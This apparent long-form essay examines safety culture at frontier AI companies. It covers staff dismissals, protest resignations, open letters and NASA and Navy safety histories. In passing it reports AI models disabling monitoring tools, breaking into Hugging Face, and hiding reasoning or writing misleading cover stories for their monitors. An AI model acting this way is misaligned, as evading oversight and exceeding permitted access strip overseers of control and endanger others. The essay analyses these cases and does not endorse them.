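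The disappearing messages may have contained confidential information or only everyday conversation. Neither the company nor the researchers can now produce them to support their case, so investigators would have to look for copies on other phones or for confidential details in what outsiders later wrote.

OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence. Mowshowitz accepted this in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, although he was very critical of the dismissals. OpenAI could still let an independent lawyer read the file and publish a conclusion without the details. A court could also order both sides to produce documents. The lawyer or the court would have to consider mixed motives, since a company can find a real breach and also be glad to lose a critic.

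SB 53 and the federal bill might protect some of what the three did, but not all of it. Balesni's proposal to a senior executive could count as a protected disclosure if he reasonably believed that it concerned a sufficiently serious danger. Conversations with Greenblatt or METR would not count, because an outside safety group is neither a public authority nor a superior. Balesni and Korbak both say OpenAI cited this outside contact when it dismissed them.

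OpenAI has faced similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really dismissed for raising a security concern with the board. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part.

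These cases make the researchers' account more plausible, but they do not show how often OpenAI dismisses outspoken safety staff. A company with thousands of employees dismisses people regularly, and reporters are much more likely to write about a safety researcher than about a salesman. To find a pattern, someone would have to compare the dismissal rate for outspoken safety staff with the rate for similar staff who keep quiet.

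### Why colleagues do not wait for the answer

Suppose an OpenAI researcher wants to show METR a worrying log. She has to decide this week, and she has only conflicting accounts of whether the company punishes such contact. To use invented numbers, she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that it does, and a 10 per cent chance that it would then dismiss her. Her risk of losing her job is therefore 2.5 per cent. If dismissal would lose her $2 million in unvested shares, emailing METR has an expected cost of $50,000. She would probably wait for a colleague to send the email, even though she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that OpenAI does not punish such contact.

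Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute, and no published survey shows how common the fear is. But the fear could do harm even if only a few people feel it, because when a model disables a monitoring system, perhaps only two or three people see the first log of it. OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models did this while working on a task, much as the evaluator's model did.

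A company can reduce this fear without settling who was right about the dismissals. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic did something like this in October, when it gave METR's staff access similar to that of employees. It told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except for categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures.

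OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was completing contracts with outside assessors. Those contracts could include a similar list, the name of someone who will decide doubtful cases within a day, and a promise that nobody will lose their job for following that person's decision. A researcher could then send METR her log, or learn which page to leave out, without working out what really happened to Korbak.

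## Resignations, open letters and the bargaining power of staff

If an employee's manager ignores her and she distrusts the reporting channel, she can still resign or join colleagues in saying publicly that the company is wrong. The economist Albert Hirschman compared such choices in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving an organisation or no longer buying from it, while voice means complaining to it. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives them more time and reason to complain.

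A complaint can be stronger when the person making it might leave. If the evaluator asks for a week's delay and her manager knows that a rival has offered her a job, he will probably listen more carefully than he would to someone who will stay whatever he decides.

But people who actually leave can no longer complain from inside. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient although it faced competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries instead of demanding improvements, and the railway could survive without them because the state covered its losses. Similarly, if the five most worried people on a safety team resign, fewer people will object at the next launch meeting, and executives may mistake that for agreement.

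Hirschman also noticed that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose mistakes harm everyone. An evaluator who resigns over a dangerous model still faces the consequences if the company launches it. This is a reason to stay and argue, but those who stay may be ignored. During the Vietnam War, American officials who doubted the war became known as the resident doubters, and their colleagues learned to predict and discount their objections. Safety researchers who object at every launch meeting could be discounted in the same way.

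### Who can afford to leave

An employee's bargaining power depends on how much her departure would harm the company and how much it would harm her. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, published by Axios on 2 October, that the best AI researchers are so scarce that competition in 2025 drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. They also get favourable vesting schedules, the timetables on which staff gain ownership of their shares, and considerable freedom to argue in public. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

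A company can probably replace an evaluator within a few months, but it will struggle to replace someone who understands why its largest training run nearly failed. The people with the most leverage are therefore often those hired to make models more capable rather than to look for hazards.

Most staff have a lot to lose by leaving. An engineer with $400,000 of shares vesting every quarter has a financial reason to stay until the next vesting date. A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave the country, so resigning in protest may mean moving her family abroad.

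Attachment to the mission also keeps people from leaving. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising very capable AI, wrote in September that AI developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible competitors. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he said he stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. Employees who believe they are in such a race may think resigning would help a more careless company.

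### The February resignations

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page, footnoted letter. He wrote of "interconnected crises" beyond AI and of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and planned to study poetry. Two days later, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in the New York Times that she had resigned because the company was introducing advertising in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's and argued that advertising would create "strong incentives to override its own rules". OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and not let them influence ChatGPT's answers.

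Hitzig's objection was easier to act on than Sharma's, because she named a product and made a prediction that people can check against OpenAI's promise. Sharma's reported reasons were broader, and an executive trying to satisfy him would hardly have known what to change. Two co-founders of xAI left the same week with friendly farewells, though Musk implied that he had pushed them out. A company learns little from a resignation unless the person leaving explains it. Tech Brew doubted that employees who gesture vaguely at existential dangers before "disappearing into the sunset" would slow anything down.

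### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. An early copy had 1,171 signatories, and there were nearly 1,400 by September, according to KSL's *Gambling with our lives*, a copy of a CNN article.

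Many of the signatories were leaders, so the letter was more a joint request to the government from employees and some of their bosses than a staff revolt. They included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

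In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz attributed the letter's wide support to its wording. The signatories asked for mechanisms that the world might need later, not for a slowdown now. They wrote of "pacing" rather than a pause, and did not spell out the danger of extinction. Employees could therefore sign whether they thought it too early to slow down or almost too late.

This also made the letter easy for companies to endorse. OpenAI said it agreed that the world might have to pace AI development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised to delay anything in these replies. The federal government has since chosen a voluntary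 arrangement in which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI developer Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge". Common knowledge means that people know what their colleagues think and know that their colleagues know it too. A model published by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978 shows why this matters. Suppose ten colleagues would all like to object to a launch. One will speak regardless, another will speak once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on, so all ten speak. If the second person instead waits for two others, only one speaks, although the group's opinions have not changed. When a letter has a thousand names, whether people speak depends much less on who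 goes first.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In his view, many people at OpenAI did not grasp what was at stake, while people at Anthropic did but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he compared this reasoning to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which people take up because they cannot stop others from bearing it.

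Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reported that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead, but worried that pressure to move fast would lead teams to cut corners. He rejects the label of whistleblower because he was only repeating in public what researchers discuss in private. He wanted American companies to agree on a slower pace, and thought that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reported that he also urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

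Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, though he considered the risk from present models low. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Marks added that concern rose with seniority and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in August for METR, also warned publicly that people might not survive the race.

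These replies probably had more influence than the resignation itself. Readers could dismiss Coxon as a junior employee who knew little about Anthropic's plans, but not Hubinger, whose job is to work on the problem. paddo (2026) made the same argument in *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post, and counted 169 million views for Coxon's first post, against 6 million for the one in which Jan Leike announced his departure from OpenAI in 2024. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit had more effect because people who had stayed used their voice.

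Anthropic replied that it had always been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But in the essay he published four days after the resignation, he proposed pacing development without halting training, whereas Coxon had said a temporary ban might be necessary. Jensen Huang of Nvidia admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

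### Doubts about unreleased models

By November, some staff doubted that their companies could safely release the models they had already built. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. These sources said the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than their public ones and sometimes impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them.

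The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that leaders would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic added that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Its point about internal models is a good one because the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. Cancelling a launch protects customers from a model, but other people may still be at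 risk if the company's own engineers use it.

Members of Congress responded to the article within a day. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Staff who testify would have to give up the anonymity that let them speak to Axios.

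### What staff pressure changed

OpenAI staff told Axios in October that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

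OpenAI's spokesperson said the company has a lot of internal debate but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". Curi also cited people close to the companies, who said that executives were adapting to political backlash and safety incidents, and that the companies wanted to influence the content of regulation because some of it seemed inevitable. All these people have an interest in their version of events. Researchers may want credit, and executives would prefer not to appear to give in to their staff.

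| What changed | Evidence of staff influence | Reasons leaders had anyway | Likely role of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman dropped a $25 million donation | Researchers had publicly criticised the group | Growing public hostility to AI | Probably substantial |
| OpenAI backed bills in Illinois and California | Staff say they pushed for the shift | The July break-in, and a wish to influence rules that were coming | Plausible, size unknown |
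| OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed tools for pacing | Over 1,100 employees asked for them | Leaders of both companies signed the letter themselves | Staff and leaders largely agreed already |
| Amodei called for slower development | Coxon resigned four days earlier | Amodei had signed the July letter and was alarmed by the break-in | Perhaps timing and attention |
| OpenAI adopted requirements that could slow releases | Staff doubted that unreleased models were safe | Its own incidents and test results | Unclear |

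A change can have several causes, so it helps to estimate how likely it would have been without the pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI would have backed the California bill with probability 0.6 if its staff had said nothing and 0.8 if they had complained. If complaints never make executives less willing, staff made the difference in (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8, or a quarter, of the cases in which the company backs the bill. One might guess that Brockman would have cancelled his donation with probability 0.2 without criticism and 0.6 with it. Criticism would then have made the difference in two-thirds of the cases in which he cancels.

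An outsider could improve on these guesses with dated internal messages that showed what executives planned before staff complained, or by looking at rival companies. If rivals whose staff stayed quiet changed their positions in the same months, technology or politics would be a more likely explanation than pressure from researchers.

The leaders who agreed with Coxon had largely made up their minds before he resigned, though the order of events can suggest that he persuaded them. Sam Altman had said in a July podcast that the industry might have to pace development. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other technology companies signed a letter calling for collective preparation for superintelligence. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) notes that more than 15 states were also investigating OpenAI by mid-September, but over the Hugging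 Face attack. Coxon's resignation did make the subject much harder for politicians and the public to ignore.

Staff influence also has limits. The day before the October Axios report, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took the dismissals as a sign that the company will tolerate only limited dissent.

### When the worried leave

Resignations also affect the companies people leave. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 staff are seriously worried about its work. Each year, 20 per cent of the worried staff and 5 per cent of the others leave, and the company does not replace them.

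| | Worried staff | Other staff | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30.0 | 70.0 | 30.0% |
| After one year | 24.0 | 66.5 | 26.5% |
| After two years | 19.2 | 63.2 | 23.3% |

After five years the share would be about 15 per cent. The company has become more relaxed about risk, even though nobody has changed their mind or been dismissed. If the company picks five people at random to review a launch, the chance that none of them is worried rises from about one in six at the start to about one in four after two years.

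Hiring can slow this change, reverse it or speed it up. The company loses 17.6 people over the two years, of whom 10.8 were worried. If it fills all the vacancies and 30 per cent of the recruits are worried, the share recovers only to 24.5 per cent. It would return to 30 per cent only if about 61 per cent of the recruits were worried, because most of the people who left were worried. In a fast-growing company, recruitment soon matters more than resignations. If the company instead hires 100 people after the two years and only a tenth of them are worried, the share falls to 16 per cent.

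The calculation treats all worried employees as equally influential, which they are not. One senior researcher whom the chief executive listens to may matter more than ten colleagues. The calculation also leaves out what people do after they leave. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, but Benton moved to METR, which examines AI companies from outside. If METR finds a fault that his old team overlooked, the company will still benefit from some of his judgement. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, made his criticism public.

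### Objections to staff power

AI researchers are unelected, and some of them now affect public policy. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Axios that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. The researchers' defenders can reply that executives are unelected too, and that the July signatories asked a government to act instead of deciding the matter themselves. Coxon likewise objected to a private company launching such a gamble from its own Slack. This defence is weaker for the Pentagon deal, where researchers were obstructing what an elected government wanted.

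Staff can also use their bargaining power to protect a chief executive from board oversight. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive.

People who sign letters or talk to reporters also select themselves. Even if all of the nearly 1,400 signatories had worked at Anthropic, which has at least 5,000 employees, they would have made up little more than a quarter of its staff. Critics go further in Coxon's case. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Townhall, points to his short time at Anthropic, a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation linked to advocates of AI regulation, and how quickly such advocates shared his posts. When asked on television whether he had worked with third parties on going public, Coxon said "Not at all". He told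 the Wall Street Journal that he had decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety.

That suggests some planning, which is common when people resign in protest and has little bearing on whether his claims are true. Hubinger and Marks did not contradict him, though they could have, but they chose to work on AI safety and are not typical employees either. An anonymous survey of all staff could address this objection and test Marks's claim that senior people worry most.

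Finally, staff have money at stake, because they own shares in companies that look more impressive when insiders describe their products as dangerously powerful. Sceptics also argue that warnings of doom could lead to rules that favour the largest companies, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, so his behaviour is hard to explain by greed. But he still holds shares in OpenAI, which might gain from rules that keep out new competitors, though probably not from a ban on improving its models.

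Shares more often give remaining staff a reason to keep quiet. When Hubinger published his estimate, his employer was about two months from selling shares to the public, and few investors pay more for a company whose own alignment lead sees no clear path to safety. Whether the concern about capture is justified depends on the rules that governments eventually write. A limit on the largest training runs would bind OpenAI and Anthropic first, whereas an expensive licence for every developer would hurt small companies most. The July letter was compatible with either rule, so its signatories will have to be more specific to answer LeCun.

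## Whether responsible practice emerges without formal structures

Many of the staff who signed letters or resigned in 2026 wanted rules that would bind every company. Others in the technology industry expect responsible practice to develop on its own if a company hires conscientious people and lets them talk to one another. On this organic view, formal structures can come later, if at all, and may do harm. If this view is right, good colleagues would help the evaluator more than a release gate would.

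### The case for informal norms

People write rules about hazards they already know. When OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared server, a team noticed, even though the behaviour did not fit the company's usual incident categories. The evaluator's checklist may cover weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm but omit a model that switches off a monitoring tool. The evaluator found the three bad runs because she read the logs to the end, which nobody had told her to do.

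Most organisations depend on people doing more than the rules require. When trade unions protest by having their members follow every rule exactly, this "work-to-rule" can badly slow a railway or a post office. Similarly, a safety team that did only what its procedures required would probably miss many problems.

Small teams can also coordinate by talking. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of six has 15, and each member can easily know what the other five are working on and worrying about. The 17 people who built OpenAI's Codex formed 136 pairs, and a company of 3,000 has about 4.5 million.

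Formal penalties can weaken a norm. In a field experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, six Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, while four others did not. Lateness roughly doubled at the six centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine. Apparently, parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting but came to see the fine as the price of a service. An AI company that lets teams skip a test in exchange for a form and a signature might similarly lead its staff to see skipping tests as acceptable as long as they complete the paperwork.

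In *Order Without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson described how ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, dealt with cattle that strayed onto other people's land. Few of them knew the relevant law well, and they rarely used it. Instead, neighbours expected an owner to fetch his animals and make good the damage. They put up with small lapses that evened out over the years, and gossiped about anyone who took advantage.

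### What start-ups do on their own

If responsible practice emerges without formal structures, it should appear in start-ups, which have few people and hardly any procedures. In a 2022 paper, James Bessen, Stephen Impink and Robert Seamans reported that 58 per cent of the 225 AI start-ups they surveyed had a set of ethical AI principles. Because principles are easy to write, the researchers also asked about costly actions, such as discarding training data or turning down business. Many companies with principles had never taken any. Those that had were more likely to share data with a large technology company or to have experience with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

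Start-ups often wrote principles without being asked, but they tended to make sacrifices for them when an outside party had set terms. The survey cannot show that the terms caused the sacrifices. Start-ups with European customers and powerful partners may make more sacrifices because they are better organised, and founders may remember their own conduct as better than it was.

Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American start-ups, most of them in health care, business analytics or fitness. Many set themselves high standards, selecting data carefully and designing evaluations to fit the task. One had academics independently validate the company's models.

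Investors and clients often did not value this care. Two entrepreneurs heard people dismiss their science as "science projects" or "high school projects". Another said that people wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy but did not ask what it measured, so the company would switch from top-3 to top-5 accuracy if necessary. Top-3 accuracy counts a model as correct if the right answer is among its three best guesses, and top-5 accuracy if it is among its five best. The same model might score 84 per cent on the first and 91 per cent on the second. One entrepreneur used varied, realistic data so that his models would work on new cases, which made his results look worse than those of competitors who had used easier data.

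Decoupling usually means keeping a formal structure for show that doesn't affect daily work. Winecoff and Watkins found an unusual form of it, in which start-ups worked more carefully than their marketing suggested. Good habits had survived inside these companies, but the founders got little credit for them from investors.

Some founders protected their standards by choosing their investors carefully. One refused clients' requests and looked for investors who shared the founder's values and would accept the lost revenue. Others avoided venture capital and raised money from many small investors, who had little control over the company. A frontier AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars has fewer such options.

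The entrepreneurs' reactions also depended on the rule. Most endorsed privacy law, and some protected privacy more strictly than the law yet required, because they already believed in it. But those who dealt with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices in the United States, mostly found its process expensive and unpredictable, though one admitted that its approval convinced customers more than statistics did. Some looked for grey areas or loopholes, even though they agreed that the public needed protection from harmful products. Good intentions were therefore not enough to make people follow a rule they found costly and arbitrary.

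These 23 people agreed to talk about their work for a $25 gift certificate, and nobody checked what they said about their own rigour. Founders who cared little about rigour may have ignored the invitation.

### Product teams in larger companies

Staff in larger companies also tend to care about ethics without being able to do much about it. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports interviews in which every respondent called ethics useful to their organisation but said that their AI development practices did not take it into account. One thought AI was not advanced enough to need much ethical thought, except perhaps at Google and a few similar companies. Few developers would say so now, but developers may still lack a method for applying ethics in their work.

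Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for a 2021 paper. Much of the work on responsible AI fell to people who did it on top of their official jobs, and their organisations mostly acted under outside pressure, such as bad press. Managers judged staff by measures that had little to do with avoiding harm, so volunteers who spent time on responsible AI could fall behind colleagues who worked on the product.

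Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Product launches determined priorities, managers wanted numbers that ethics staff could seldom provide, and frequent reorganisations disrupted the relationships these staff relied on. No procedure required product teams to listen to them, so they had to persuade colleagues one at a time, at the personal risk of annoying them. This risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. Without formal procedures, responsible practice of this kind continues only as long as someone is willing to take this risk.

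David Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 more, across five continents, about their ethical concerns. These ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even engineers in relatively strong positions often could not resolve their concerns, because they feared for their jobs or their organisation rewarded something else. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need more power to act on the problems they see, not only more help in spotting them.

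*AI Ethics* (2022), a survey of 99 practitioners and lawmakers from twenty countries, found that the most common obstacles were a lack of ethical knowledge, legal frameworks and monitoring bodies. The lawmakers may have been more likely than the engineers to notice missing laws, but the result fits what engineers told Widder.

More recent evidence supports this. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, summarises a 2025 study by Kallina and colleagues of how American AI companies consult outsiders. The companies mostly collected commercially useful comments, usually began late in development, and rarely asked people who are affected by the product but do not use it. A product team under pressure will naturally talk to its customers first, even if its members care about the other people affected.

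People who care about bias can all miss the same problem. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for how ill patients were. But Black patients in the United States receive less care for the same illness, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but did not notice this flaw. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers found the flaw by comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were, a check that a company can require for every model.

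Most of these studies rely on interviews with people who already took ethics seriously, and none followed a company before and after it adopted a formal structure. Their evidence that caring about ethics is not enough is therefore stronger than their evidence that formal rules would have been enough.

### NASA's two shuttle accidents

Older hazardous industries have longer records than AI development, and NASA's is the best known. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up with seven people on board after hot gas escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the rules, rejecting the common explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule.

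Diane Vaughan called what went wrong before the *Challenger* disaster the normalisation of deviance, the process by which people come to accept something that their own standards once ruled out. Engineers had designed the shuttle's booster joints so that hot gas would never damage the O-rings, but from 1981 some O-rings came back damaged. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and found that some safety margin remained, and NASA's formal reviews accepted the risk. Engineers judged new damage against the damage already accepted rather than against the original design. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, but waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

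The same could happen to the evaluator's result. Suppose the company launches a model that switched off its monitoring in 7.5 per cent of runs, and nothing bad follows. If the reviewers of each later version accept up to 1.5 times the rate accepted last time, they could be tolerating 57 per cent after five more versions (7.5 × 1.5⁵) without any reviewer having approved a dramatic change. A fixed written limit would prevent this, but only if leaders cannot waive it as easily as NASA waived its own.

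The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. The engineers had worked mainly from flights with damaged seals. A chart of all 23 flights whose boosters had been recovered would have shown heat damage on each of the four coldest and on only three of the other 19. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

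C(7,4)/C(23,4) = 35/8,855,

or about 0.4 per cent. These engineers did speak up, at some risk to their careers, but they worked in a culture that discounted any worry without numbers. A dull rule that every analysis must include the flights where nothing went wrong might have helped them more than extra courage.

NASA then set up a new safety office at its headquarters. But in 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way home, killing another seven people, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the earlier missions for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times to get images of the wing in orbit. Managers wanted evidence that the damage was dangerous before asking for images, but the engineers needed the images to get that evidence. One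 engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it to the managers.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident wrote that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It also found that NASA's safety staff were funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. As part of its remedy, the board therefore recommended a formal structure, a technical authority with its own budget and the sole power to grant waivers. Before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA's culture had hidden the danger, and staff had recorded their decisions under rules that did not stop them. In both cases, NASA made reforms only after a crew had died.

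### Submarines, airliners and aircraft carriers

The US Navy adopted a narrow set of strict rules in response to the loss of the submarine USS *Thresher*, which sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe joint failed. The Navy had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 joints of that type and found 14 per cent below standard, which suggests about 400 substandard joints in all, but it let the submarine sail without testing the rest.

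Within two months of losing the submarine *Thresher*, the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or let it surface if water gets in. Shipyards must keep verifiable evidence of every critical part and repair, and the Navy certifies a submarine only when this evidence is complete. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has accepted. Culture supports these rules through yearly training, which reminds staff what happened to *Thresher*'s crew and why the paperwork exists.

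The Navy had lost 16 submarines to accidents between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the next 40 years, but it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, in 1968. Better designs explain part of this improvement. Kroll and colleagues cite *Scorpion* as an example of a permanent rush culture, because the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner. The cause of the sinking remains disputed. But the Navy told Congress in 2003 that *Scorpion* had never received SUBSAFE certification, so operational pressure could still keep a submarine outside the rules five years after the loss of *Thresher*.

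Aviation had a different problem in 1974, when one airline's warning did not reach another. That December, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots. United's culture had worked well, but TWA's crew never heard the warning.

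The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. It removes names before analysing the reports, and the regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The norm of reporting grew among pilots after a formal promise had made it safe. Kroll and colleagues value such systems because they protect the person who reports and oblige organisations to take notice.

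The best evidence for informal practice comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. From the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that authority on a carrier shifted to whoever knew most about the problem at hand, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In a much-repeated story from USS *Carl Vinson*, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders diverted airborne aircraft to land bases, and later honoured him at a ceremony.

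No rule can make a sailor admit such a mistake. But carriers also have thick manuals and constant drills, and the junior sailor's power to stop a landing is an accepted part of the procedure. The Navy learned many of its procedures from accidents. For example, it improved firefighting training after a fire on USS *Forrestal* killed 134 people in 1967. Researchers chose to study these organisations because of their good records, which made it hard to tell skill from luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a long series of close calls in the American command of nuclear weapons, which also appeared to have an excellent safety record.

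### Robinson's argument about OpenAI

David Robinson wants AI companies to adopt such habits before they have a disaster of their own. At OpenAI, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Financial Express. In an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic explaining his resignation, he argued that critics need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture.

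Robinson blamed the pace of launches at OpenAI and a habit of trial and error that had served the company well when its models were weaker. He did not blame his former colleagues, who he said "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his description of a safety approach that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". If he is right, OpenAI has the conscientious staff that the organic view depends on, and they have not been enough. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought he should have stayed to fight for a change but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving.

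OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It said it was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. These measures are relevant, and the company had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But they address particular faults, and Robinson's complaint was about the company's optimism in dealing with all of them.

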